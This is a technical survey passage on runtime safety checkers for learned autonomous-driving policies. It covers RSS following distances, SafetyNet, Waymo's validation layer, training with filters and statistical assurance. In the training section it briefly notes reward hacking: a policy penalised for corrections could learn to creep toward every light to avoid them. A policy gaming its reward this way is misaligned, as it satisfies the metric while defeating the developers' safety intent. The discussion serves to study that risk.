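Proposals are usually based on what other road users will probably do, but the checker has to allow for everything they could legally do. For example, a vehicle travelling at 20 m/s on a motorway might be able to brake at up to 8 m/s² or accelerate at up to 3 m/s². Its front could then be anywhere in a 5.5-metre stretch after one second, a 22-metre stretch after two seconds, and a 48.5-metre stretch after three. A checker that required a whole 8-second proposal to avoid all these areas would reject nearly everything in dense traffic. Accepting only the first part of the proposal, together with a fallback, avoids many of these rejections.

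*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) calls the resulting property legal safety, meaning that the car never causes an accident, no matter which legal behaviour other road users choose. In critical urban scenes recorded in real traffic, the car carried out only safe paths, even when a planner with no information about other road users made the proposals. *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (Pek, 2020) reports more than a hundred tests with a BMW 7 Series, in which the other moving vehicles and the pedestrians were simulated. Pek also used the checker with machine-learned planners, and Wang and Althoff placed a similar one around a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

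Legal safety is a guarantee about collisions, but the same induction works for traffic rules that forbid something, if the fallback also obeys them. For a red light, the fallback is to stop before the line. The exact wording of a rule matters, because if a car had to stop at every yellow light, one travelling at 10 m/s only 5 metres from the line would have no lawful option when the light changed. Under Maierhofer and colleagues' braking limit of 4 m/s², stopping from this speed takes 12.5 metres, so a car this close may continue. Rules that require the car to act are harder to guarantee this way. Sun and colleagues' version of the red-light law also requires a car turning right to get moving within 2 seconds if nobody has priority, so braking to a standstill breaks that rule.

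### The following distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, provides a simple formula for one such check. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed it at Mobileye. For a car following another, the worst case is that the leader brakes as hard as possible while the follower is still accelerating and needs time to respond. The minimum gap is

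$$d_{\min} = v_r\tau + \tfrac{1}{2}a\tau^2 + \frac{(v_r+a\tau)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}$$

or zero if this is negative. Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\tau$ is the response time, and $a$ is the most the rear car accelerates during that time. The rear car then brakes at $b_r$ or harder, and the front car brakes at no more than $b_f$.

With both cars at 20 m/s, a response time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the follower and 8 m/s² for the leader, this gives

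$$10 + 0.25 + \frac{21^2}{8} - \frac{20^2}{16} = 10 + 0.25 + 55.125 - 25 = 40.375 \text{ m}$$

The follower covers up to 10.25 metres before it responds and 55.125 metres while braking. The leader stops after 25 metres. If the gap falls below 40.4 metres, the follower has half a second to respond and must then brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that the follower never hits the leader as long as the assumptions hold. In dense traffic, the checker calculates the car's highest permitted acceleration relative to each nearby vehicle separately and applies the lowest limit, which keeps the calculation fast.

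The required gap depends heavily on how hard the leader is assumed to brake. It shrinks to 15.4 metres if the leader can brake no harder than the follower's 4 m/s², and grows to 65.4 metres if the leader can stop instantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that very cautious values would prevent normal traffic flow, and they want regulators to set the values.

RSS formalises the duty of care rather than the traffic code. Under this principle of liability law, people must take reasonable care not to harm others. The RSS rules include keeping a safe distance, not cutting in recklessly and being careful where visibility is limited.

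### What the guarantee assumes

In *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, Althoff and Dolan (2014) claim safety only for the uncertainties and behaviours in their model. If the model is wrong, the guarantee can fail even when the proof is correct.

Runtime checking depends on correct perception. Pek and Althoff assume that the car detects every obstacle as soon as it enters the field of view, and Sun and colleagues assume accurate sensor data. If the checker and the policy share a perception system that misses a cyclist, the cyclist is missing from the input to both.

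Other road users have to stay within the assumed limits. In the RSS example, if the car in front brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops after 20 metres instead of 25, so the car behind could need a gap 5 metres longer than it has. Pek and Althoff criticise RSS for assuming that other people follow common-sense rules, but their own approach, legal safety, relies on people obeying the law. Pek told Inverse, "You're 100 percent safe against legal safety", though the article notes that this excludes malicious driving, such as deliberately driving into traffic. Ordinary violations are a bigger concern, since most vehicles in Maierhofer and colleagues' motorway recordings broke at least one rule. Pek and Althoff say that their prediction adjusts when a particular road user misbehaves. They add that after a collision one could prove that someone else had broken the rules, which helps to settle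 liability but doesn't prevent the crash.

The car also has to respond as the model predicts. Suppose the road is slippery and the follower in the RSS example can brake at only 3 m/s² instead of 4, while the leader still brakes at 8. Starting from the supposedly safe gap of 40.4 metres, the follower can hit the leader at 10.5 m/s, or 38 km/h.

Finally, the checker needs enough computing time. The work grows with the number of road users, so a busy junction takes longer to check than an empty road. In *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, Gruber and Althoff start with a rough, cautious calculation and refine it if time remains. If time runs out, the cautious result may reject a plan that a finer calculation would have accepted.

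Even if the assumptions are correct, the program could contain a mistake. For the part of RSS that concerns distance along the road, *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a theorem prover, software that checks every step of a mathematical proof, to show that the model avoids collisions. It then translates the model into executable code so that the proof still holds for the code.

### SafetyNet and a planner trained on 300 hours of driving

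*SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021) combined a learned planner with a rule-based checker at Woven Planet, a Toyota company. The planner learned by imitating 300 hours of driving in Palo Alto and San Francisco. The checker rejected any proposal that was physically infeasible, came too close to the predicted position of another road user, ran a stop sign or red light, violated the right of way or left the road. After rejecting a proposal, it generated alternatives that kept a steady speed, kept a distance or made an emergency stop. Of those that passed the same tests, the car carried out the one closest to the original proposal.

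In closed-loop simulation on recordings that the planner hadn't trained on, the researchers counted these events per 1,000 miles:

| Event | Planner alone | With checker |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Falling behind the human driver | 213.9 | 277.0 |

The checker reduced collisions by 95%. It also made braking smoother, because the planner alone often braked abruptly. But the car drove too slowly more often. With the checker, even planners trained on less than 50 hours of data had almost no collisions, which is consistent with the induction, which does not depend on how good the policy is.

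The planner alone had a collision about every 11 miles (coming within 5 centimetres of an obstacle or the road edge counted as one). Learned planners have improved a lot since 2021, as the self-play results described earlier show, so a checker has fewer errors to correct. The 95% figure is therefore weak evidence of how much a checker would add to a current policy. Vitelli and colleagues show the checker stopping the car from running a red light but don't report how often traffic violations occurred with or without it.

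A road test in San Francisco also covered more than 150 miles with safety drivers, and the fallback was in control about 7.9% of the time. At the simulated collision rate, only 0.7 collisions would be expected in 150 miles, so the road test was too short to confirm the reduction.

SafetyNet also lacks the induction guarantee. It checks a proposal against the predicted movements of other road users, but doesn't require that a safe fallback still exist after the car has followed the proposal. In one simulated failure, the car followed an accepted proposal close to the line separating it from oncoming traffic. An oncoming vehicle then suddenly changed speed, and by then no fallback could keep a comfortable distance.

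### Enforcing traffic law on Apollo

Sun and colleagues tested their checker in three simulated junction scenes, chosen because Apollo often broke the traffic-light law in them. They ran each scene 100 times without the checker and 100 times at each of 13 thresholds. At a higher threshold, the checker intervenes when a plan is further from breaking the law.

| | Double-lined junction | Single-direction junction | T-junction |
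|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful runs, Apollo alone | 40 | 18 | 45 |
| Lawful runs, best threshold | 99 | 96 | 55 |
| Lawful runs, threshold 0.6 | 98 | 91 | 55 |
| Lawful runs, threshold 1.0 | 80 | 35 | 43 |
| Plans altered, threshold 0.6 | 6% | 3% | 8% |
| Plans altered, threshold 1.0 | 17% | 43% | 52% |

The best threshold differs between scenes, and the researchers found it using the same runs they report. A car needs one threshold for all junctions, and 0.6 does nearly as well as the best threshold for each scene. At 1.0 performance collapses, because many legal plans have a robustness of exactly 1 and the checker starts repairing them unnecessarily.

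In the first two scenes, Apollo broke the law by hesitating at a green light. The checker made it drive on, which cut the average trip through the double-lined junction from 71 to about 45 seconds. At the busy T-junction, Apollo's own emergency stop took priority over the checker's changes. The improvement there, from 45 to 55 in 100 runs, could be due to chance. The checker took less than 2.5 milliseconds per plan on average and never more than 12. The tests couldn't cover rules on fog lights and turn signals because the simulated car had neither.

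### The Bergamo highway experiments

In *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues tested a checker at the University of Bergamo on agents from a 2025 case study. Each agent could speed up, slow down, hold its speed or change lanes. One version had learned to avoid collisions, while an adversarial version had been rewarded for causing them. The checker replaced the agent's choice with "slow down" whenever the gap to the vehicle ahead was below the RSS distance. The researchers ran each of 24 configurations 50 times, for up to 100 simulated seconds per run.

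There were 210 crashes in 400 runs without the checker and one crash in 800 runs with it. The adversarial agents caused 200 of the 210. The ordinary agent crashed only on a three-lane road, where the checker reduced its crashes from 10 in 100 runs to none.

The one remaining crash happened when the perception assumption failed. The program could observe only the four nearest vehicles ahead. When these were in other lanes, it couldn't see the next vehicle in its own lane until it had overtaken one of them, and with one decision per second it then reacted too late. With two decisions per second, the researchers saw no crash in 100 runs. They had verified beforehand that the checker always orders "slow down" when the measured gap is too small, but that proof doesn't cover vehicles the program can't see.

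The ordinary agent never crashed on the single-lane road, so those runs show the cost of checking a policy that didn't need it:

| Checker, one decision per second | Distance in 100 s | Choices changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 km | – |
| Always assumes top speed and a stationary leader | 0.08 km | 15% |
| RSS distance | 0.89 km | 21% |
| RSS distance, and speeds up when the gap is large | 1.44 km | 40% |

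Under the strictest rule, the car almost stopped, partly because of the agent's own driving. The checker slowed the car until the vehicle ahead was out of sight and then no longer intervened, but with no vehicle in front of it, the agent slowed to a halt by itself. The adversarial agent, which always tried to accelerate, covered 1.34 km under the same rule. An intervention can thus put a policy into a situation that it handles badly.

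On the three-lane road, the checker also moved the car to the right whenever the lane on that side was free, but this reduced the ordinary agent's distance in the right-hand lane from 1.79 to 1.34 km. Bombarda and colleagues explain that the agent had already learned to keep right, while the checker waited for the lane to be completely free. They define "free" only by the vehicles ahead, so the rule could move the car into the path of a faster one coming from behind.

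### False alarms when violations are rare

Even a very accurate checker can intervene mostly by mistake. Assume that a policy makes 10 proposals a second and that one in 100,000 breaks a rule. The checker catches 99% of these and wrongly rejects 0.1% of the legal ones. A million proposals, or about 28 hours of driving, then contain 10 violations, nearly all of which the checker catches. It also rejects about 1,000 legal proposals. The share of interventions that are justified is

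$$\frac{0.00001 \times 0.99}{0.00001 \times 0.99 + 0.99999 \times 0.001} \approx 1\%$$

That averages one needless intervention every 100 seconds. Successive proposals are similar, so the false alarms would cluster, and passengers would notice fewer but longer interruptions.

If better training makes violations ten times rarer, the number of false alarms stays the same, and only 0.1% of interventions are justified. At the original violation rate, half of the interventions would be justified only if the checker wrongly rejected no more than about one legal proposal in 100,000. With 100 needless interventions for every justified one, the checker reduces harm overall only if a needless intervention does less than a hundredth of the harm that a justified one prevents. Easing off the throttle probably meets that condition, but hard braking with another car close behind may not.

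An intervention can also be correct under the checker's rule and still be unnecessary. The Bergamo agent that never crashed on the single-lane road drove closer than the RSS distance, so intervening was correct under the rule. Pek's method intervenes at the last moment when a safe fallback still exists, and he reports that tests with recorded traffic did not show overly conservative driving. Waiting that long reduces the number of interventions but can make the remaining ones more abrupt.

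### Long-term plans and people's intentions

In Huang and colleagues' example of the truck and the no-overtaking sign, a checker that looks only 2 seconds ahead would notice the violation too late. To prevent the violation, the checker would have to know about the sign in advance and require a fallback that returns the car to the right-hand lane in time. Simply extending the prediction leads to more rejections, because the areas that other vehicles might occupy grow quickly.

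Rules that depend on intentions are hard to check even over short periods. Sun and colleagues' formulas use a yes-or-no value for whether a pedestrian with priority is nearby, but position and speed alone don't reveal whether someone standing at a crosswalk wants to cross. If the checker counts everyone at the kerb as wanting to cross, the car stops for people who don't. If it waits until someone steps into the road, it misses failures like the one Sisask and colleagues observed, in which their policy drove past most waiting pedestrians. The car's own plans matter too, because it must signal before changing lanes. The navigation route shows upcoming turns, but the checker has no information about a lane change until the policy proposes one.

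## Why developers do both

A runtime checker usually brakes to keep a car from running a red light, and it has to brake hard if it detects the problem late. A policy that has learned to stop at red lights slows down earlier, so the checker has nothing to correct. Developers who combine the two expect training to make violations rare and the driving smooth, and they expect the checker to catch some of the remaining violations.

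Suppose two policies each meet a million red lights. One proposes to run 1 in 100 of them, and the other, which is better trained, proposes to run 1 in 10,000. Both use the same checker, which catches 99% of violations and wrongly intervenes at 0.1% of the lights where the proposal was lawful.

| | Policy with 1 in 100 | Policy with 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Violations proposed | 10,000 | 100 |
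| Violations caught | 9,900 | 99 |
| Needless interventions | 990 | 1,000 |
| All interventions | 10,890 | 1,099 |
| Red lights run | 100 | 1 |

The weaker policy with the checker runs 100 red lights, as many as the better policy would run without it. The better policy with the checker runs one. The checker also intervenes less often with the better policy, at about every 910th light instead of every 92nd. This drop is only tenfold because most of the interventions with the better policy are false alarms.

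The calculation assumes that the checker catches 99% of either policy's violations. But the checker may rely on the same perception system as the policy. If 50 of the better policy's 100 violations happen because that system misreads the light, the checker misses all 50, and the car runs about 50 red lights instead of one. Training removes common mistakes most easily, so the violations that remain may also be hard for a checker to catch.

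Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, take the division of labour furthest. Their checker lets simulated vehicles act only in ways that leave all of them able to brake to a stop without hitting each other or the lane boundary. They write that because this prevents collisions whatever the policy proposes, the policy affects only efficiency: how often the checker intervenes, how often vehicles have to brake, and how quickly they arrive. In a test with recorded traffic of 1,264 vehicles at a roundabout, there were no collisions, and the median travel time was 14% shorter than the human drivers'. But the guarantee doesn't cover traffic law, and it requires all vehicles to broadcast their positions and routes without delay, which human-driven cars don't do.

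### Waymo's account

Waymo's commercial system combines training with a checker, according to its December 2025 post *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*. The company trains large "teacher" models to "generate safe, comfortable, and compliant action sequences". Because these are too big to run in a car, it trains smaller "student" models to reproduce what they do. Waymo also trains the driving model in simulation by reinforcement learning, using a learned Critic that evaluates how well it drives. On the road, a separate validation layer verifies the paths that the driving model generates.

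Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, which Thirumalai wrote in August 2026, adds that this layer checks every proposed path against physical constraints and traffic laws. If a path exceeds a limit or risks a collision, the layer acts as a "hard backstop". Thirumalai told Axios that even the best models hallucinate, and that a car, unlike a chatbot, cannot refresh and try again.

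Waymo also gives an example of what training adds. If a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lanes beside it are clear, a path past it could satisfy every physical and legal limit. Waymo's vision-language model can recognise the fire and prompt the car to turn around or take another route. A checker could do the same only if someone had written a rule about burning vehicles.

#### A checker that is partly learned

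Thirumalai calls the validation layer "AI-based" and lists reinforcement learning among its techniques, so it does more than evaluate written rules. He doesn't explain which parts are learned. A braking limit is easy to write as a formula, but deciding whether a pedestrian has priority may take learned judgement.

*Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one way to train a checker, a network that receives the current situation and another controller's proposed command and outputs the command to carry out. The reward includes a fixed penalty for breaking a constraint and a penalty that grows with the square of the change to the proposed command. The developer has to balance these penalties, as with any policy trained by reinforcement learning. If the penalty for changes is too large, the trained checker may let violations through, and if it is too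 small, the checker may intervene needlessly.

#### How independent the layer is

Thirumalai describes the layer as independent. According to the December post, however, the model that generates the car's paths also produces signals for validating them, so at least part of the layer's input comes from the model it checks. If that model misses a temporary sign, the layer may miss it too, unless it has another source of information.

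The Critic has a similar limitation. Thirumalai warns that without a good critic, the driving model risks "grading its own homework". But Waymo builds the driving model, the simulator and the Critic from the same foundation model, so they may have some of the same blind spots.

Everything public about this design comes from Waymo. Its posts don't list the traffic laws the layer checks, and they give no figures for how often it intervenes or how many violations it prevents. Waymo reports more than a tenfold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers, but that figure doesn't separate the effect of training from that of the checker, and it measures crashes rather than compliance with traffic laws.

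Waymo also has reasons to present its design favourably. Jones (2025), in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, notes that the December post followed deadly incidents involving pets, although a spokesperson denied that it was a response to bad press. Axios observes that the safety standards Waymo promotes favour a company with its head start.

Having both parts hasn't prevented serious problems. In November 2026, California ordered Waymo's cars off its freeways, citing an "imminent hazard" (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). The company referred to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide (Sataua, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). The driving model and the validation layer may both have misinterpreted the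 changed road layout, but a fault in the layer's rules or its fallback could also have contributed.

### What other developers have published

Researchers at three other companies have published designs that combine training with runtime enforcement, all described in earlier sections. The papers are first-hand accounts, but they are two to ten years old and don't establish what the companies' cars use today.

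| Company | Learned part | Check on the road | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Generates paths | Separate, partly learned validation layer | Description of the design |
| Mobileye | Chooses aims, such as a target speed | Planner with fixed safety constraints | Mathematical argument |
| Woven Planet | Plans a path | Written rules and a fallback | Collision rates in simulation, 150 miles on the road |
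| Nuro | Generates several paths | Learned risk estimate that discards some of them | Collision rates in simulation |

Woven Planet provides the most useful evidence for judging the two approaches together, because Vitelli and colleagues compared the same planner with and without its checker. Axios reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi instead develop a single network that turns sensor data into steering commands, though they may also use a separate checker.

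### Training with the checker switched on

A developer can train the policy first and add the checker later, or train with the checker active. In the second case, the policy proposes an action, the checker corrects it if necessary, and the simulator carries out the resulting action.

Suppose that near a red light, the checker lowers any proposed speed above 5 m/s to 5 m/s. Proposals of 6 m/s and 15 m/s then have the same result and earn the same reward, so training does not favor the slower one. The policy may learn to propose 15 m/s near every red light and rely on the checker to slow the car.

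The corrections also make it unclear which action the training program should record. If it records the proposed 15 m/s with the reward for driving at 5 m/s, it credits the policy with a good result that the checker produced. If it records 5 m/s, the reward matches what the car did, but the policy might almost never have proposed that speed itself. Such records violate the assumption of some reinforcement learning algorithms that their data come from the current policy.

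Subtracting a penalty for each correction deals with the missing preference. If $u$ is the proposal, $\tilde{u}$ the action the car carries out and $r$ the ordinary reward, the new reward is

$$r - \alpha\,(u-\tilde{u})^2$$

With a weight $\alpha$ of 0.01, the policy loses 1 point for proposing 15 and 0.01 points for proposing 6. Training now pushes the policy to slow down by itself.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compared these options on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a drone that moves in a vertical plane, using five learning algorithms and ten training runs for each. Penalising corrections led to the highest reward and the fewest interventions. On average, it also did better than training without a checker. Recording the corrected action helped when the checker had substituted the nearest safe action, but did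 harm when it had substituted a random safe one.

All the checked versions stayed safe throughout, whereas the unchecked ones still had violations after training converged. But both tasks are far simpler than driving. Krasowski and colleagues acknowledge that real traffic rules, such as waiting at red and then moving off safely but quickly at green, are more complex than the rules researchers usually test. They also warn that a penalty on corrections can lead to reward hacking. A car could avoid corrections at junctions by creeping towards every light, including green ones.

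#### A drone that couldn't fly without its filter

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured how much a policy comes to depend on its checker. They trained a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight in 5 seconds, with up to 250 points for staying close to the path. The permitted area was 5% smaller than the figure, so a drone that followed the path exactly would break the limits. They then tested each version with and without the safety filter:

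| Training | Score with filter | Score without filter | Abruptness with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 | 16.4 |
| No filter, small penalty for violations | 210 | 222 | 4.7 |
| Filter, correction weight 0.1 | 213 | 11 | 9.4 |
| Filter, correction weight 1 | 214 | 31 | 7.5 |
| Filter, correction weight 10 | 211 | 211 | 3.8 |
| Filter, correction weight 100 | 202 | 202 | 3.0 |

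Abruptness measures how quickly the motor commands change. (The scores with the filter vary by about 15 points between runs, so the small differences among them mean little.)

At weights of 0.1 and 1, the drone flew well with the filter but could barely fly the course without it. A weight of 10 removed this dependence and barely lowered the score, while a weight of 100 made the drone fly more cautiously. No version was safe on its own, since all of them broke the limits without the filter.

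*Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) gives the general reason for doing both. A policy trained with a filter still needs the filter on the road because the guarantee applies only to the corrected action.

The table also shows that a policy can learn much of this without a filter in training. A small penalty for violations brought the score to 210 and removed most of the abruptness. On a real drone, the version trained with a larger penalty scored 312 out of 375, compared with 316 for the best version trained with the filter and 264 for the version with neither. It also flew more smoothly than the version that scored 316.

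The clearest benefit of filtering was safety during training. In simulation, 67% of training steps broke a limit with the small violation penalty, compared with 0.2% with the filter. This matters a lot for a drone that learns by flying, but less for a driving policy that crashes only in a simulator. The fastest-learning unfiltered version needed 1.8 times as many steps to pass 200 points as the fastest filtered one, but each filtered step took five times as long, so the filtered version needed almost three times as much computing time. A simpler filter could reduce that time.

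A policy can need less correction as it learns. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter* (2025), which trains a vehicle to drift, the filter changed the policy's proposed actions heavily at first and much less later. Training also converged faster with the filter than without it.

#### One condition for the reward and the checker

A developer can also use the checker's condition to calculate a reward, without correcting any actions. The car from the previous section could still stop before the parked lorry, but not after another second at the same speed. Xu and colleagues' reward penalises the proposal to continue at that speed, whereas a collision penalty comes only with the crash, after the decisive mistake.

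The same safety condition applies at three stages. It provides a reward while the policy first learns to drive, and collisions fell rapidly within the first 80 of 500 training rounds. It then serves as the checker when the policy drives. When the policy has to adapt to a new map, the checker stays active during training, and each correction lowers the reward. The policy is therefore trained and checked against the same definition of safety, but a mistake in that definition would affect every stage.

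### When a checker doesn't limit performance

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a checker can make a policy safer without reducing its performance, although people often assume otherwise. The theorem applies to a perfect filter, which leaves safe actions alone and replaces every other action with a safe one. An action is safe if it keeps the system in the largest set of states from which it can avoid failure forever.

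The reason is fairly simple. Take the best policy among those that never fail. It proposes only safe actions, so the filter never changes any of them, and the policy earns as much with the filter as without it. The highest possible return with the filter is therefore at least as high as this policy's return. It can't be higher, because everything the system does with the filter is safe, and no safe behaviour earns more than the best safe policy. In symbols,

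$$V^*_{\text{filtered}} = V^*_{\text{safe}}$$

where $V^*$ is the highest achievable return. A policy that training brings close to the best return with the filter will come equally close to the best safe return, provided that the same filter stays in place on the road.

The theorem applies only to the corrected actions, so it holds however many unsafe actions the policy proposes. It is therefore consistent with the example of the drone that flew well with its filter but barely flew without it.

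#### What the theorem requires

Each episode has to start in a state from which the system can remain safe. The behaviour of the environment must not change over time, and the learning algorithm has to converge. The result describes the policy at the end of training and doesn't guarantee that it will converge quickly.

The hardest condition to meet is that the filter be perfect. In the lorry example, a car that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 10 metres to stop. A filter that assumes only 2.5 m/s² requires 20 metres, and the policy can never use the extra 10 metres, however long it trains. Filters for real traffic include such margins because they must allow for wet roads and unpredictable drivers.

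A perfect filter also requires knowing which actions are safe before the policy tries them. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers the case where the probability of each outcome is not known in advance. Cautious exploration may then prevent the policy from discovering a faster or even a safer route, because it may take repeated attempts to learn that an action that looks risky is safe.

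#### Results with learned filters

Oh and colleagues tested their approach on a simulated two-wheeled robot. In one task, the robot had to reach a goal without touching four pillars or crossing a wall. In the other, it had to drive quickly around a circle inside a wall. They trained a fallback controller by reinforcement learning and used it in two filters. One used a network's estimate of whether the robot was safe. The other simulated the proposed action followed by the fallback, and allowed the action only if the robot would end up in a known safe state, such as standing still.

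Over five training runs per task, the filter that used the simulation had no violations. The filter that used the network's estimate had some, but fewer than either method without a filter. Policies trained with the filters had returns at least as high as those trained without them, and on the circle task the simulation filter led to clearly higher returns.

This comparison is relevant to checkers with learned parts, such as Waymo's. A checker can use a learned fallback and keep its guarantee if it verifies where the fallback leads. Using a network to judge whether a situation is safe makes wrong answers possible again. But the robot had an easier task than a car, because the pillars and walls never moved and it could always stop safely. A car that stops in a motorway lane may cause a crash.

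### Using interventions as training data

Each intervention identifies a situation that the policy got into by itself and in which the checker rejected its proposal. Recorded human driving often lacks examples of such situations. In *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026), a trained teacher takes over when a student policy is about to make a dangerous lane change. The student learns from these interventions as well as from its own driving, and the teacher steps in less as the student improves. The paper warns that a policy can otherwise become too dependent on the outside controller.

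Copying every correction would be a mistake, though. About 1,000 of the 1,099 interventions with the better policy described at the start of this section were false alarms. A policy trained to imitate all of them would mostly learn to brake at the wrong time, so someone has to separate out the false alarms first. The one violation that the checker missed would still be missing from the data.

Even a justified correction can be a poor training example. If the checker brakes hard 15 metres before a stop line, it prevents a violation, but a good driver would have started slowing much earlier. The most useful example is a new trajectory towards the same stop line, with gentle braking from further away.

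Waymo describes a process of this kind. Its Critic flags poor driving in recordings from the driverless cars, and the company generates better alternatives as training data. It tests the retrained model in simulation before releasing it. The process covers all the driving that the Critic flags, and Waymo doesn't specify whether that includes interventions by the validation layer.

### Putting the constraint inside the network

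A developer can build a constraint into the network as its last layer. The earlier layers produce a raw plan, and this last layer changes it to the nearest plan that satisfies the rule. The layer runs both in training and on the road.

The constraint layer would change the plan of 46, 49 and 52 km/h to 46, 49 and 50 on a road with a limit of 50. A rule-derived loss with a weight of 1 left the car at 51.5 km/h. The layer limits the speed to 50 regardless of what the recorded driver did, and it has no weight to tune.

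Krasowski and colleagues describe a layer of this type called OptLayer, which other researchers used in 2018 to keep a simple robot arm from colliding with obstacles. The layer solves a small optimisation problem each time the network produces a command, and training can trace corrections back through the solution. It works only if both the constraints and the model of the robot's motion are linear. A speed limit meets this condition, but a right-of-way rule that depends on how hard another driver would have to brake is much harder to express this way.

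The layer can also prevent training from correcting the network's mistakes. It outputs 50 whether the third speed in the raw plan is 52 or 80, so the imitation loss is the same and training doesn't move the raw speed towards the limit. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) addresses this with an "anticipation loss", which grows with the difference between the raw and the corrected action. This loss also keeps the corrections small enough that the paper's approximate calculation of them remains accurate.

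Another option is to rescale the network's output so that it always falls within the permitted range. Suppose the network can steer between −10 and 10 degrees, but only −4 to 4 degrees is safe at the moment. The layer multiplies each command by 0.4, so 5 degrees becomes 2. Different commands still have different effects, so the network can learn which ones work better. But Krasowski and colleagues' version requires the permitted range to have the same centre as the full one. If a car approaching a red light may only brake, the permitted accelerations all lie on one side of that centre, and the method doesn't apply. In their experiments, it worked well for the pendulum and had mixed results for the drone.

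A constraint layer is less independent of the network than a runtime checker is. If the network doesn't detect a red light, a layer that relies on the network's perception won't apply the red-light constraint. A developer who uses such a layer may therefore still want a separate checker after it.

### When the two work against each other

The main objection to combining a policy with a checker is that they may issue conflicting commands. Suppose a policy has learned from human drivers to follow at 30 metres when travelling at 20 m/s, while the checker requires the RSS distance from the previous section, about 40 metres. At 41 metres the policy accelerates to close the gap. Once the gap falls below the required distance, the checker brakes at 4 m/s². The gap grows, the checker stops braking, and the policy accelerates again. The passengers feel the car speed up and brake repeatedly, although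 the policy alone would have driven smoothly.

Engineers call this chattering. It happened with the drone, whose commands were far more abrupt when it had trained without information about the limits. A clash can also leave the car almost stationary, as happened under the strictest checker in the Bergamo experiments.

One remedy is to make the checker intervene more gently. Xu and colleagues criticise checkers that switch straight from the policy's proposal to full braking, and theirs makes the smallest change to the proposal that keeps the vehicles safe. In the car-following example, such a checker could limit the acceleration as the gap approached 40 metres, and the car would settle at roughly that distance. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) points out that most checkers, including those that make the smallest change, intervene only once a safety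 margin reaches a threshold. It argues for combining the policy and the fallback more gradually.

The other remedy is to train the policy to keep 40 metres by penalizing either corrections or violations. The drone results suggest that this works, since both kinds of penalty reduced the abruptness by more than half in simulation.

Training a policy around one checker creates another problem when the checker changes, for example because a new law requires a longer following distance. Oh and colleagues' theorem assumes the same filter in training and on the road, so it no longer applies after such a change. The drone trained with a correction weight of 1 lost most of its score when it flew without its filter, while the one trained with a weight of 10 scored 211 with or without it. Removing a filter is a more drastic change than adjusting its limits, but a developer who expects to update the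 checker has good reason to choose the higher weight.

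## How strong is the evidence that each approach gives?

Before a driverless car enters service, its developer has to show its own managers and, in many countries, an authority that the car will obey the rules. Engineers call the evidence and argument that justify confidence in such a claim assurance. For a policy trained to follow the rules, developers usually make a statistical claim, for example that the car ran no red lights in 100,000 encounters with them. For a runtime checker, they claim that no plan it accepts breaks the written rule, provided that the checker's assumptions hold.

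### What a clean test record proves

Suppose that a policy breaks a rule with probability $p$ each time the rule applies, and that encounters are independent. The chance of $n$ encounters without a violation is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

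After 300 encounters without a violation, the tester can rule out violation rates above about 1%. Ruling out rates above one in a million takes 3 million such encounters.

A policy has to be much better than the target to pass reliably. If its true rate is one in 10 million, ten times better than required, it still has a 26% chance of at least one violation in 3 million encounters. One violation doesn't have to end the test, but it raises the number of encounters needed for the same bound:

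| Violations seen | Encounters needed for a bound of one in a million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3 million |
| 10 | 17.0 million |

These figures assume that the tester fixes the test length in advance and does not change the policy during the test. Retraining the policy after a violation produces a new policy, so the count restarts at zero.

Such a test takes longer for rules that apply less often. If 1,000 cars each meet 100 red lights a day, they reach 3 million encounters in a month. If each car meets an active level-crossing signal once a week, the same number takes 58 years. In simulation, 3 million km with one red light per kilometre would cost less than $15 at Gigaflow's rate of less than $5 per million km. But the resulting bound would apply only to simulated red lights. The Gigaflow policy received its surroundings as data, so the test would not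 include cases where the car misreads a light.

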